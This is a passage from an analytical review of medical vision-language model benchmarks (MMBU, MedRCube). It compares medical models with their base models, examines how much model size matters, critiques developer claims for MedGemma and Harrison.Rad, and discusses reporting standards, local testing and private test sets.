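The fairest test of this claim compares a medical model with the general-purpose model it came from. D'Cunha and colleagues made such comparisons on MMBU. The two models tied, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 68% of closed classification questions for MedGemma-4B, 74% for Lingshu-32B and 75% for OctoMed-7B. These three medical models had the largest gains over their base models, at most 5.6 points. Only about half of the medical models beat their base models.

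The next table subtracts each base model's F1 from the medical model's on the three closed classification tasks.

| Medical model | Base model | Whole image | Region in a box | Outlined region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoMed-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.102 | +0.026 | −0.031 |
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma-3-4B | +0.021 | +0.057 | +0.079 |
| OctoMed-2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.021 | −0.018 | −0.028 |
| Lingshu-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +0.013 | 0.000 | +0.044 |
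| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-4B | −0.018 | +0.021 | −0.001 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | −0.097 | −0.058 | −0.081 |
| Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.099 | −0.080 | −0.119 |

The medical model is ahead in nine of the 21 comparisons. Most scores have a 95% interval that extends 0.01 to 0.02 on either side, so gaps of 0.02 or less are doubtful. MedGemma-4B is the only model that improved on all three tasks.

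The two lowest-scoring models were Lingshu-7B, which scored below chance on all three tasks (0.150 on whole images, against 0.199 for random choice), and LLaVA-Med-7B, which scored below chance on two. Unreadable answers count as wrong, so these models may have become worse at following the answer format without losing any medical knowledge. Either way, their answers would be less useful to someone who wants to process them automatically.

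Another measure in the same paper suggests the opposite. D'Cunha and colleagues also plotted each model's scores in eight biomedical domains on a radar chart and calculated the area inside the curve. Lingshu-7B has a larger area than its base model (0.50 against 0.43), but Lingshu-32B has a much smaller area than its base model (0.70 against 1.03). However, the area depends on the order of the domains around the chart, because it is calculated from the products of neighbouring scores. A model that scores 0.6 in four domains and 0.2 in the other four gets an area 50% larger if the four strong domains are side by side than if strong and weak domains alternate. D'Cunha and colleagues warn that the area does not measure accuracy, and the F1 scores are better evidence.

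In the results split by submodality, medical models beat non-medical ones 62% of the time, with an average F1 lead of 0.08. The medical models did best on near-infrared imaging, phase contrast microscopy and specular microscopy, which have little use in radiology.

#### Older benchmarks

Developers often support this claim with scores on SLAKE, VQA-RAD and PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. D'Cunha and colleagues compared medical models with their base models on these benchmarks and on the matching parts of MMBU. Every medical model beat its base on the older benchmarks. On the MMBU subsets, OctoMed still beat its base, MedGemma scored about the same as its base, and the Lingshu models scored lower than theirs.

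One possible reason is that some developers train on the older benchmarks' training questions. D'Cunha and colleagues mention this explanation but note that their comparison can't separate it from other differences between the benchmarks. Whatever the cause, a gain on SLAKE or VQA-RAD is weak evidence of a gain on other images of the same kind.

#### Gains on MedRCube

Lingshu does very well on MedRCube, where four medical models appear in the same table as their base models. The next table gives each medical model's lead over its base model in percentage points, calculated from the scores Bao and colleagues published.

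| Subtask | Lingshu-7B | Lingshu-32B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | LLaVA-Med-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +13.5 | +9.5 | +0.8 | −14.7 |
| Disease diagnosis | +20.6 | +18.6 | −6.1 | −13.0 |
| Abnormality diagnosis | +11.5 | +14.0 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Severity grading | −3.0 | −4.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Modality recognition | +1.0 | +4.5 | −0.7 | −47.0 |
| View recognition | +51.7 | +27.3 | +38.7 | +25.3 |
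| Organ recognition | +16.1 | +9.8 | +8.6 | −48.1 |
| Brain | +24.4 | +20.9 | −6.6 | −19.4 |
| Breast | −2.1 | +5.3 | −18.3 | −16.1 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that medical models have the greatest advantage on high-level tasks, and that specialization is most likely to help on brain and breast images. The first conclusion is true of the two Lingshu models on diagnosis, but they did worse than their base models on severity grading, which is also a high-level task. The largest gains in the table are on view recognition, a low-level task, partly because both 7B base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, scored far below chance there.

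The gain on brain images also comes from Lingshu. The best brain score among the other 12 medical models is 47.2%, below the 54.6% scored by the general-purpose InternVL3.5-8B. The subtask results don't support the claimed result on breast images, where the 14 medical models average 33.4% and the 15 general-purpose models with downloadable weights average 39.1%.

Lingshu-7B's 13.5-point gain on MedRCube is hard to reconcile with its losses on MMBU. MMBU includes a lot of laboratory imaging that MedRCube lacks, so Lingshu's training may suit MedRCube better. Lingshu's developers may also have trained on some of MedRCube's source datasets. Bao and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate a model's ability from gains due to familiarity with a dataset.

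#### General-purpose models after fine-tuning

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* that developers may not need to train medical models, because a general-purpose model can catch up with a little fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task). They compared five models related to CLIP, which matches images with text, on six diagnosis datasets, and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med on four sets of questions.

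Without fine-tuning, the medical models usually beat the general ones on the kinds of images they had trained on. On slides of lymph nodes that may contain cancer, the three medical CLIP models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.76, and the two general ones had 0.52 and 0.53, hardly better than chance. But MedCLIP, which trained on radiology images, had an AUC of 0.48 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, lower than both general models. Zhong and colleagues describe the medical models' advantage in answering questions as consistent across datasets, but in their results LLaVA, a general model, beat LLaVA-Med on SLAKE by 2 points on open questions and 6 on closed ones.

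After fine-tuning, the general models beat the medical models in every case, but in this comparison Zhong and colleagues had fine-tuned only the general ones. The general models had seen labelled examples of the task and the medical models had not. Their tables also contain the scores of medical models after the same fine-tuning, which make a fairer comparison:

- On CheXpert, the best medical model had an AUC of 0.904 and the best general model 0.866.
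- On the lymph node slides, the best models of both kinds reached 0.999.
- On the question sets, LLaVA-Med was ahead of LLaVA on seven of eight scores, by less than three points on six of them and by 7.6 points on closed VQA-RAD questions.

A hospital with its own labelled images could therefore start from either a medical or a general model and often get similar results. Without labelled images, it has to rely on the model as released, and the choice of medical model then matters a great deal. Of two medical models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lingshu-7B found most of the collapsed lungs in the audit by Kale and Bajwa, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B found none. The claim that medical training makes a model better is true of some models on some tasks, but the label "medical" is little help in identifying which ones.

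### Size no longer matters

Bao and colleagues split the models with downloadable weights at 10 billion parameters and compared the best model on each side. They found gaps under 2.5 points for both general-purpose and medical models, and concluded that large models have no decisive advantage. In the published totals, which include the ROCOv2 items, the gaps are 2.3 points for general-purpose models and 2.7 for medical ones. Both gaps are larger than the sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the larger models probably have a small lead even by this measure.

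A comparison of the best models depends heavily on which models are included. Comparing models within a family is more informative, because the larger and smaller versions usually have similar training. MedRCube includes eight families with models on both sides of 10 billion parameters. For each family, the table gives the largest model's lead over the best model below that size.

| Family | Overall | Disease diagnosis | Abnormality diagnosis | View recognition |
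|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, 7B to 34B | +6.9 | +14.6 | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 32B | +6.7 | +2.1 | +11.7 | +24.7 |
| Hulu-Med, 4B to 32B | +6.3 | +8.3 | −12.1 | +11.3 |
| HealthGPT, M3 to XL32 | +5.1 | +1.0 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| Lingshu, 7B to 32B | +2.7 | +0.1 | +14.2 | +0.3 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B to 38B | +2.3 | +7.5 | −18.1 | +3.0 |
| InternVL3, 8B to 14B | +0.5 | +7.4 | +3.7 | −12.7 |
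| Qwen3-VL, 8B to 32B | −0.7 | −7.1 | +5.5 | +12.7 |

In six of the eight families, the larger model scores 2.3 to 6.9 points higher overall, and in the other two the gap is within sampling error. Gaps of less than about 3 points on disease diagnosis, 6 on abnormality diagnosis and 8 on view recognition could be noise.

The subtask results explain why some totals barely change with model size. Lingshu-32B is 14 points better than Lingshu-7B at abnormality diagnosis but scores almost the same on disease diagnosis, which makes up a third of the items. Qwen3-VL-32B is worse than the 8B version at disease diagnosis but about 2.3 points better on all the other items combined. InternVL3.5-38B is better than its 8B version at disease diagnosis, but its 21.2% on abnormality diagnosis is no better than guessing. HuatuoGPT-Vision's 7.6-point gain on abnormality diagnosis isn't meaningful either, because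 it only raises the model from below chance to exactly chance. In almost every family, the larger model is better on at least one task, but there is no task on which the larger model is always better.

MMBU shows a clearer effect of model size. On closed questions about whole images, the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL had F1 scores of 0.109, 0.249 and 0.320, and the 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL had 0.293, 0.321 and 0.350. The newer 4B model beat the older 7B one, and on MedRCube, Qwen3-VL-8B beat Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 55.1% to 53.1%. A table that mixes generations of models makes size look less important than it is, because a recent small model can match an older large one.

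#### A small medical model against a large general one

Bao and colleagues also argue that medical training matters more than size, because Lingshu-7B outperforms the much larger InternVL3.5-38B. Lingshu-7B leads by 131 correct answers out of 7,626, or 1.7 percentage points. It is 21 points ahead on brain images and 15 on breast images, but 5 points behind on chest images, 4 on lung images and slightly behind on heart images.

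Lingshu-7B's overall lead over InternVL3.5-38B comes from MedRCube's two ultrasound datasets. On their 1,115 items, Lingshu-7B got 640 right and InternVL3.5-38B got 388. On the remaining 6,511 items, InternVL3.5-38B leads by 121 correct answers, or 1.9 points. The result is good evidence that Lingshu-7B is better on those two datasets, but weak evidence about the effects of medical training and model size in general.

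The claim still holds for MedRCube's total score, where a recent model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can come within 2 or 3 points of the best large models with downloadable weights. Someone who needs disease diagnosis could use Lingshu-7B without losing accuracy compared with the 32B version, but the smaller model scores 14 points lower at naming visible signs such as nodules.

### A new model leads

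Most claims of this kind come from the developer, who chooses the tests, the averages and the competing models.

#### MedGemma in 2025

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) states that MedGemma improves on the base Gemma 3 models on every benchmark used. The report's tables support this for all the medical image tests, but MedGemma-4B scored lower than Gemma-3-4B on college biology questions (70.8% against 77.8%) and on MMMU, a general test with images (47.3% against 48.8%).

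They also write that MedGemma beats much larger commercial models at classifying medical images. The breakdown by specialty gives a more mixed picture:

| Images | MedGemma-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, 450 items | 69.8% | 37.1% | 42.7% |
| Skin, 1,996 items | 71.8% | 52.5% | 81.0% |
| Retina, 3,161 items | 64.9% | 14.4% | 27.7% |

MedGemma is far ahead on tissue and retina images and 9 points behind on skin. Both leads are much too large to be sampling noise, but all three test sets are private. The retina test has five possible answers, one for each grade of diabetic eye disease, so guessing would score 20%, and Gemma-3-4B scored below that. The report doesn't include a score for always choosing the most common grade. If 65% of the patients had no eye disease, a model that always answered "none" would match MedGemma on this test.

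For chest X-rays, the report gives only averages, over five findings on two datasets and three findings on another. These averages can hide a failure like the one in Kale and Bajwa's audit, where MedGemma-4B missed most of the collapsed lungs. The choice of labels matters even more. On MIMIC-CXR, a US collection of chest X-rays, MedGemma had a macro-F1 of 88.9 when Google used radiologist-checked labels and excluded missing or uncertain ones. It had 40.5 on a different selection of images from the same collection, with missing and uncertain labels counted as negative. MedGemma beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on both versions, by 3.1 and 8.6 points, so its lead is more robust than either score.

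Google's researchers mark which test sets come from sources that MedGemma never trained on, and they warn that rising scores on older public benchmarks may partly reflect leaked test questions.

#### MedGemma 1.5 in 2026

According to Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, the new model also improves accuracy on two-dimensional images. A chart in the technical report summarizes this with a "medical image interpretation" score, an equal-weight average of seven results. The table lists these seven and two others that Google left out of the average. It assumes that the average uses the MIMIC-CXR classification score with checked labels; using the other one changes the result by less than 0.1.

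| Result | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Change | In the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports | 21.9 | 27.2 | +5.3 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 88.9 | 89.5 | +0.6 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 48.1 | 48.2 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 | 50.1 | 48.4 | −1.7 | Yes |
| Tissue samples | 69.8 | 70.0 | +0.2 | Yes |
| Skin | 71.8 | 73.5 | +1.7 | Yes |
| Retina | 64.9 | 76.8 | +11.9 | Yes |
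| SLAKE | 72.3 | 59.8 | −12.5 | No |
| VQA-RAD | 49.9 | 48.1 | −1.8 | No |

The average of the seven rises by 2.6 points, and retina images account for 1.7 of them. The gain on tissue samples is one image out of 450, and the gain on skin is within sampling error. Including SLAKE and VQA-RAD reduces the average rise to 0.4 points. Also including MedXpertQA, a set of exam questions with and without images on which the new model improved from 18.8% to 26.4%, brings the rise to 1.1 points.

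The gain in report writing depends on which older score is used as the baseline. The older report gives a score of 29.5 for a version of MedGemma-4B that had not gone through the last stage of training, which is higher than the new model's 27.2. The older model's other scores in the table match those published in 2025, so Google probably didn't rerun it with the prompts it had since revised and tuned for MedGemma 1.5. Google's researchers note that prompt changes sometimes had a significant effect.

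D'Cunha and colleagues tested both models on MMBU. The new model scored lower on all three closed classification tasks: 0.278 against 0.317 on whole images, 0.204 against 0.240 on regions in a box, and 0.322 against 0.402 on outlined regions. All three gaps are larger than their sampling error. The two models tied on open classification, and the new one was slightly ahead on closed questions (0.309 against 0.299) in a smaller comparison under an older set-up.

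MedGemma 1.5 has new abilities. Its average overlap with the correct box when locating structures on chest X-rays rose from 3.1% to 38.0%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 39.1%. Its accuracy on private three-dimensional MRI data rose from 51.3% to 64.7%. The claim that it is better at two-dimensional images in general is true of retinal images but few other types.

#### Harrison.Rad 1.5

A developer can also put its model in the lead through its choice of competitors and settings. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues report that Harrison.ai's model for X-rays and mammograms was the only system to pass a simulated UK radiology exam and had the highest accuracy on closed questions across body regions. They break the results down by body part and question type, which is better than most developers do.

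Mall and colleagues chose the baselines, including MedGemma, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested several other open models but removed those they manually judged unsuitable. On closed questions, the company's own models ran under a constraint that forces every answer into a readable format. They mention no such constraint for MedGemma or the two chest X-ray models in the comparison, so those models could lose points for badly formatted answers. Some of the test sets are internal.

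The cited independent evidence concerns the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1. In a study with radiologists from three hospitals, every reader preferred its reports to those of the other models. In a separate evaluation, reviewers found 65.4% of its reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of those written by radiologists. These results make it plausible that the new version leads on X-rays, but they aren't evidence about CT, MRI or ultrasound, which the model doesn't cover.

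#### Frontier models on MMBU

D'Cunha and colleagues ran their eight-part comparison under one protocol and had no model of their own to promote. The table splits each model's average into its four closed and four open scores, and also gives its score on the private part of the hard set.

| Model | Average of eight | Closed | Open | Private hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | 0.554 | 0.352 | 0.336 |
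| GPT-6 Astra | 0.425 | 0.511 | 0.340 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.515 | 0.294 | 0.274 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.396 | 0.511 | 0.282 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.365 | 0.484 | 0.246 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.361 | 0.465 | 0.257 | 0.270 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.343 | 0.443 | 0.243 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.164 | 0.174 |

Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.8 points overall. Claude Sonnet 5, also an Anthropic model, judged the open answers and might have favoured Opus 5.5. But the lead is 4.3 points on closed questions, which a program scores, and only 1.3 points on open ones, so the judge can't be the main reason for it.

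The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. On the 9,303 private hard questions, the lead is 3.2 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.3 points if the two models' answers were unrelated, so it is too large to be chance. On the 3,162 public hard questions, the lead is 2.2 points with an uncertainty of 2.4, so it could be chance. All nine models with hard-set scores did worse on the private questions. Those questions may just be harder, but they are the safer guide because their answers are private.

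Half of Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the average comes from one of the eight subtasks, closed classification of whole images, where Opus 5.5 scores 0.580 and Astra 0.469. Astra is second on the average but seventh of eight models on that subtask. It is behind GPT-6 Sol (0.534) and GPT-6 Luna (0.480) and almost level with Qwen3.8-27B (0.468). Its second place on the average depends on open questions and object detection. Opus 5 has a lower average than GPT-6 Sol but scores higher on the private hard set.

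Opus 5.5 holds first place at every step of the check except open object detection, where Astra leads. This ranking covers only the models that D'Cunha and colleagues had tested by October 2026, and both companies have released newer models since.

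## Reporting the results and choosing a model from them

MedRCube's results table gives 18 percentages for every model but no item counts. A reader has to add up the sizes of the source datasets to find out how many ultrasound images an ultrasound score is based on.

### What a good report contains

A good report starts with a table of item counts for each combination of labels, rather than for each label separately. This table combines body region and modality, using the dataset sizes that Bao and colleagues list.

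| | X-ray | CT | MRI | Ultrasound | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0 | 235 | 235 | 759 | 1,229 |
| Chest | 3,096 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 3,201 |
| Heart | 0 | 0 | 420 | 0 | 420 |
| Lungs | 0 | 950 | 105 | 0 | 1,055 |
| Breast | 365 | 0 | 0 | 356 | 721 |
| All | 3,461 | 1,290 | 760 | 1,115 | 6,626 |

Half of the 20 combinations are empty, and six of the other ten come from a single dataset. The breast score is about half mammograms and half ultrasound. Two thirds of the ultrasound items show the brain. Such a table shows users whether the benchmark covers their work.

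The scores need the same treatment. Lingshu-7B scores 57.40% on ultrasound and Gemini-3-Pro scores 42.87%, but the one-way tables don't show whether the lead comes from brain or breast images. Subtracting the ultrasound results from the brain and breast results shows only that Lingshu-7B also leads on the other 835 brain and breast items (CT scans, MRI scans and mammograms), by 63.0% to 51.0%.

Each score also needs a confidence interval and a floor, which should be the higher of the chance level and the best score obtained without the images.

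Benchmark builders should choose and publish the rule for calculating the headline score before they see any results. They should report the score on the worst subtask alongside it. With equal weight for each body region, Lingshu-7B averages 63.60% and Gemini-3-Pro 61.76%. Both do worst on breast images, where the gap is much wider, with Lingshu-7B at 52.98% and Gemini-3-Pro at 37.45%. The lowest score among many small subtasks is partly due to chance, so it makes sense to pick the worst subtask only from those with enough items. With 300 items, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 6 points either side of the score.

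Finally, a good report comes with a file of item-level answers. Each row holds one model's answer to one item, with the correct answer, the labels, the source dataset and a code for the patient. For MedRCube this would be 33 × 7,626 = 251,658 rows, which is a small file. Anyone could use it to regroup the items, count refusals, run a paired test or apply different weights. The file wouldn't have to contain images, so licences that forbid sharing them are less of an obstacle.

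### A sample table

This table applies these rules to the two models, whose overall scores differ by half a point. The floor is the highest score that any of Bao and colleagues' six test models reached without the images. The last column treats the two models' answers as unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably a little smaller.

| Subtask | Items | Floor | Lingshu-7B | Gemini-3-Pro | Lingshu-7B's lead |
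|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1,229 | 30.57 | 63.79 ± 2.7 | 51.59 ± 2.8 | 12.2 ± 3.9 |
| Chest | 3,201 | 46.44 | 62.26 ± 1.7 | 64.70 ± 1.7 | −2.4 ± 2.4 |
| Heart | 420 | 31.43 | 68.33 ± 4.4 | 88.81 ± 3.0 | −20.5 ± 5.4 |
| Lungs | 1,055 | 40.57 | 70.62 ± 2.7 | 66.26 ± 2.9 | 4.4 ± 4.0 |
| Breast | 721 | 37.03 | 52.98 ± 3.6 | 37.45 ± 3.5 | 15.5 ± 5.1 |
| Ultrasound | 1,115 | 26.75 | 57.40 ± 2.9 | 42.87 ± 2.9 | 14.5 ± 4.1 |
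| Disease diagnosis | 2,445 | 35.39 | 65.69 ± 1.9 | 57.91 ± 2.0 | 7.8 ± 2.7 |
| Abnormality diagnosis | 514 | 27.54 | 26.26 ± 3.8 | 42.02 ± 4.3 | −15.8 ± 5.7 |
| Severity grading | 568 | 32.91 | 36.09 ± 3.9 | 35.39 ± 3.9 | 0.7 ± 5.6 |
| Locating a lesion | 1,000 | 60.00 | 42.40 ± 3.1 | 45.30 ± 3.1 | −2.9 ± 4.3 |
| All items | 7,626 | 34.15 | 59.86 ± 1.1 | 59.35 ± 1.1 | 0.5 ± 1.6 |

Some scores look weaker when compared with the floors. Gemini-3-Pro's 37.45% on breast images is no better than what HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B scored without seeing them. Lingshu-7B is at the floor on abnormality diagnosis, and both models are far below the floor on locating lesions.

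### What current guidance asks for

The main checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging is CLAIM. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents the current version, which has 44 items that a panel of 72 doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians agreed on in two survey rounds. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines in health research, lists this version. Authors mark each item yes, no or not applicable, and are encouraged to give page and line numbers for a yes and reasons for the other two.

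| Part of the report | CLAIM items | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 | Hypotheses stated in advance, to limit data dredging |
| Test size | 21 | The number of test cases and how the authors arrived at it |
| Metrics | 28 | Metrics that address what matters most for the clinical problem |
| Uncertainty | 29, 38 | Measures such as 95% confidence intervals, and significance tests for comparisons |
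| Subgroups | 37, 38 | Scores for demographic subgroups, and the groups where the model works best and worst |
| Errors | 39 | A table of predicted against actual answers |
| Other hospitals | 33 | Tests on external data, or a reason for their absence |
| Floors, weighting rule, item-level answers | None | |

CLAIM is a checklist for studies of a particular model, not for benchmarks that rank many models, which probably explains the last row. Item 43 covers where readers can get the software, the trained model and the data, but not the model's answers, so a benchmark could meet every item and still publish a total that nobody can recalculate.

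CLAIM leaves the choice of metric to authors, and *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for making it. Users first describe their problem in a "problem fingerprint", which records, for example, whether the outline or only the position of a structure matters, how small the structures are and how unbalanced the classes are. They then follow a decision tree to suitable metrics. The framework treats naming a disease from a whole image as classification and finding a lesion as object detection, which have different metrics. It covers only problems with a fixed set of categories, so it doesn't help with free-text reports. It also warns against averaging scores as if all images were independent when they come from several hospitals or when some patients have more images than others.

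Among newer guidelines, STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026) criticises STARD-AI's length and lack of detailed instructions for authors. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies of language models in healthcare and emphasises reporting performance task by task, according to thenote.app's *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) points out that these checklists are not interchangeable because they have different purposes.

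Regulators are stricter than most journals about reporting uncertainty. According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval. Researchers have no equivalent consensus guideline yet, but their paper includes a decision tree for choosing an interval method.

### Choosing between two models half a point apart

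Lingshu-7B answered 39 more of the 7,626 questions correctly than Gemini-3-Pro, a difference well within chance variation. The overall scores give no reason to prefer either model, so the choice depends on what the buyer will use it for.

A buyer can combine weights with minimum scores. Weights let strength in one subtask make up for weakness in another, while a minimum score rules out a model that is too weak on any subtask the buyer needs. In this example, the whole confidence interval must lie at least 10 points above the floor, which is an arbitrary margin. A model that meets this minimum is getting useful information from the images but may still be far too inaccurate to use on patients.

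An ultrasound service gives ultrasound results all the weight. Lingshu-7B and Gemini-3-Pro both pass the 36.75% minimum, since the lower ends of their intervals are 54.5% and 40.0%. Lingshu-7B leads by 14.5 points, with an uncertainty of 4.1 points, so it is the clear choice. Gemini-3-Pro's 20-point lead on heart images is irrelevant here because all of MedRCube's heart images are MRI scans.

**A mixed department** might estimate that 40% of its work is chest imaging, 20% lungs, 20% brain, 10% heart and 10% breast. The weighted scores are then

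Lingshu-7B: 0.4 × 62.26 + 0.2 × 70.62 + 0.2 × 63.79 + 0.1 × 68.33 + 0.1 × 52.98 = 63.9

Gemini-3-Pro: 0.4 × 64.70 + 0.2 × 66.26 + 0.2 × 51.59 + 0.1 × 88.81 + 0.1 × 37.45 = 62.1

Lingshu-7B leads by 1.8 points, with an uncertainty of 1.6. The lead also depends on how the body regions are weighted. If heart imaging made up more than about 17% of the work and the other regions shrank in proportion, Gemini-3-Pro would be ahead. That result isn't a reliable guide for a heart clinic, though, because most of MedRCube's heart items are probably about structures and scan types rather than disease.

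The minimum scores make more difference than the weights. Lingshu-7B passes on all five body regions, but Gemini-3-Pro fails on breast images. Gemini-3-Pro just passes on abnormality diagnosis, where Lingshu-7B fails. Both fail on severity grading and on locating lesions.

The department could therefore use Lingshu-7B to suggest diagnoses, but shouldn't use either model to grade severity or locate lesions. Of the 33 models that Bao and colleagues tested, only Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reach the minimum score on breast images, and only Gemini-3-Pro and Hulu-Med-4B reach it on abnormality diagnosis. A department that needs one model for both may be right to buy none of them, even though a ranking would still put one first.

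Some considerations in choosing a model don't appear in the scores. A hospital can download Lingshu-7B's weights and run the model on its own computers, but it would have to send patients' images to Google to use Gemini-3-Pro.

### Why the choice needs a local test

The ultrasound service's choice is based on two datasets, one of brain scans made for surgical navigation and one of breast scans. Most ultrasound departments also examine abdomens, pregnancies and blood vessels, but MedRCube has no items on these exams. Its items are four-option multiple-choice questions about single images, whereas sonographers work with moving images and aren't given possible answers.

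Results on one benchmark may also fail to carry over to another. Lingshu-7B ranked second of 33 models on MedRCube but scored below random choice on all four closed tasks in D'Cunha and colleagues' larger comparison. D'Cunha and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found medical models very sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to differences between scanners and institutions. A hospital can't tell from either benchmark how Lingshu-7B would perform on images from its own scanners.

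A hospital's own cases are external data for a model's developer, so running the model on them is the kind of testing that CLAIM's item 33 calls for. A useful local test would use the prompt that staff will use and consecutive cases, so that nobody picks the clear ones. It would compare both models with a radiologist's answers on the same cases. The hospital should set its minimum scores before looking at the results.

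Such a test needs few cases if the expected gap is large. If exactly one of the two models is right on 45% of cases, a test on about 170 cases has an 80% chance of confirming a 14.5-point lead. Confirming the mixed department's 1.8-point lead would take more than 10,000 cases, so that department would do better to check minimum scores.

For a dangerous finding, the number of positive cases matters more than the total. If a model finds 57 of 60 cases of a disease, its recall is 95%, with an interval from 86% to 98%. A hospital where 5% of scans show the disease would need about 1,200 consecutive scans to collect those 60 cases. Adding older positive cases would save time, but it would make the share of "yes" answers that are right look higher than it would be in practice.

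### Objections to detailed reporting

The most serious objection is that a long table invites cherry-picking. Eight of MedRCube's 33 models come first on at least one of the 17 subtasks, so each of them could be advertised as a first-place model. One of them, Hulu-Med-4B, is best at abnormality diagnosis but 19th overall. Printing the best result in bold makes this worse. Christodoulou and colleagues found that more than 80% of papers do this, usually without a significance test. Bao and colleagues do it for every column, including the one for chest images, where Lingshu-32B leads by four answers out of 3,201.

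The objection is right about bold type, which should mark only leads larger than their uncertainty. But leaving out the subtask results wouldn't stop cherry-picking, because developers could still choose among their own results. Google, for example, averaged seven results for MedGemma 1.5 and left out two on which the model had got worse. A complete table from an independent evaluator lets readers find results that developers' advertising omits.

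Scores on small cells are noisy, but this is less of a problem in MedRCube than its 160 possible cells suggest. Only ten combinations of region and modality have any items, and two of the eight tasks appear to use only ROCOv2 images, which belong to no cell. That leaves at most 60 occupied cells, with an average of at least 110 items. A score on 110 items has an uncertainty of up to 9 points, which is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not to rank similar models. For smaller cells, a report can give the raw count, such as 7 of 12, and merge cells by a rule fixed in advance.

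Many readers want only a ranking, and a report can give them one without hiding the other results. Models that the test can't separate should share a place. On MedRCube, for example, Lingshu-7B and Gemini-3-Pro would share second. The ranking could also mark any model that scores below a set minimum on some subtask.

The last objection is that developers will train their models to do well on the categories a benchmark reports. They already train for the total, where the same improvement counts far more in some categories than in others. On MedRCube, a 10-point gain on disease diagnosis adds 3.2 points to a model's overall accuracy, while the same gain on view recognition adds 0.4, so a developer who looks only at the total has little reason to fix view recognition. Training for a category is good if the model gets better at the task itself. It is harmful if the model learns the answers to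 particular questions or patterns specific to one dataset, and a benchmark can detect some of this by keeping part of the test private.

### Public and private test sets

MMBU's hard set has 3,162 public questions, with published answers, and 9,303 private ones. If a developer trained a model on the public answers, its public score would rise and its private score would stay about the same. D'Cunha and colleagues give both scores for nine models:

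| Model | Public | Private | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.370 | 0.336 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.348 | 0.304 | 4.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.338 | 0.298 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.318 | 0.274 | 4.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.248 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.279 | 0.270 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.261 | 0.238 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.254 | 0.218 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.197 | 0.174 | 2.3 |

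The average drop of 3.3 points doesn't mean that all nine models trained on the public questions. The private set includes sources whose licences restrict sharing, and D'Cunha and colleagues warn that the drop is a poor measure of difficulty because the two sets come from different sources.

Comparing one model's drop with the others' is more useful. A model that would score 30% without memorisation, but had memorised a tenth of the public answers, would gain about 7 points on the public set, so its drop would be around 10 points instead of 3. None of the nine models has a drop close to 10 points. Each drop has an uncertainty of just under 2 points, so memorising only a few per cent of the answers would be hard to detect. The models also rank the same on both sets, except that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol change places.

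Even when the questions are private, a model could have trained on the images and labels behind them, because most of MMBU's source datasets are public. D'Cunha and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out datasets that developers often use to train medical models. But they ran the commercial models through the companies' own services, so those companies received the private questions. Anthropic also received correct answers, because its Claude Sonnet 5 judged the models' open classification answers against them.

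Developers can also overfit to a private test set by trying many versions of a model and publishing the best score, a practice that Christodoulou and colleagues list among the causes of false claims. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, with a true score of 30%, and their errors are unrelated. The best score will be about 3.8 points too high on a test of 500 questions, but only 0.9 points on one of 9,303. A large private set and a limit on the number of attempts both reduce this overfitting.

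Releasing item-level answers also conflicts with privacy, because a file with the correct answers would make the private set public. A benchmark can release the full file for the public part and a table of subtask scores, with counts and intervals, for the private part. MMBU publishes a single private score for each model, so readers can't see which tasks or modalities account for the drop.
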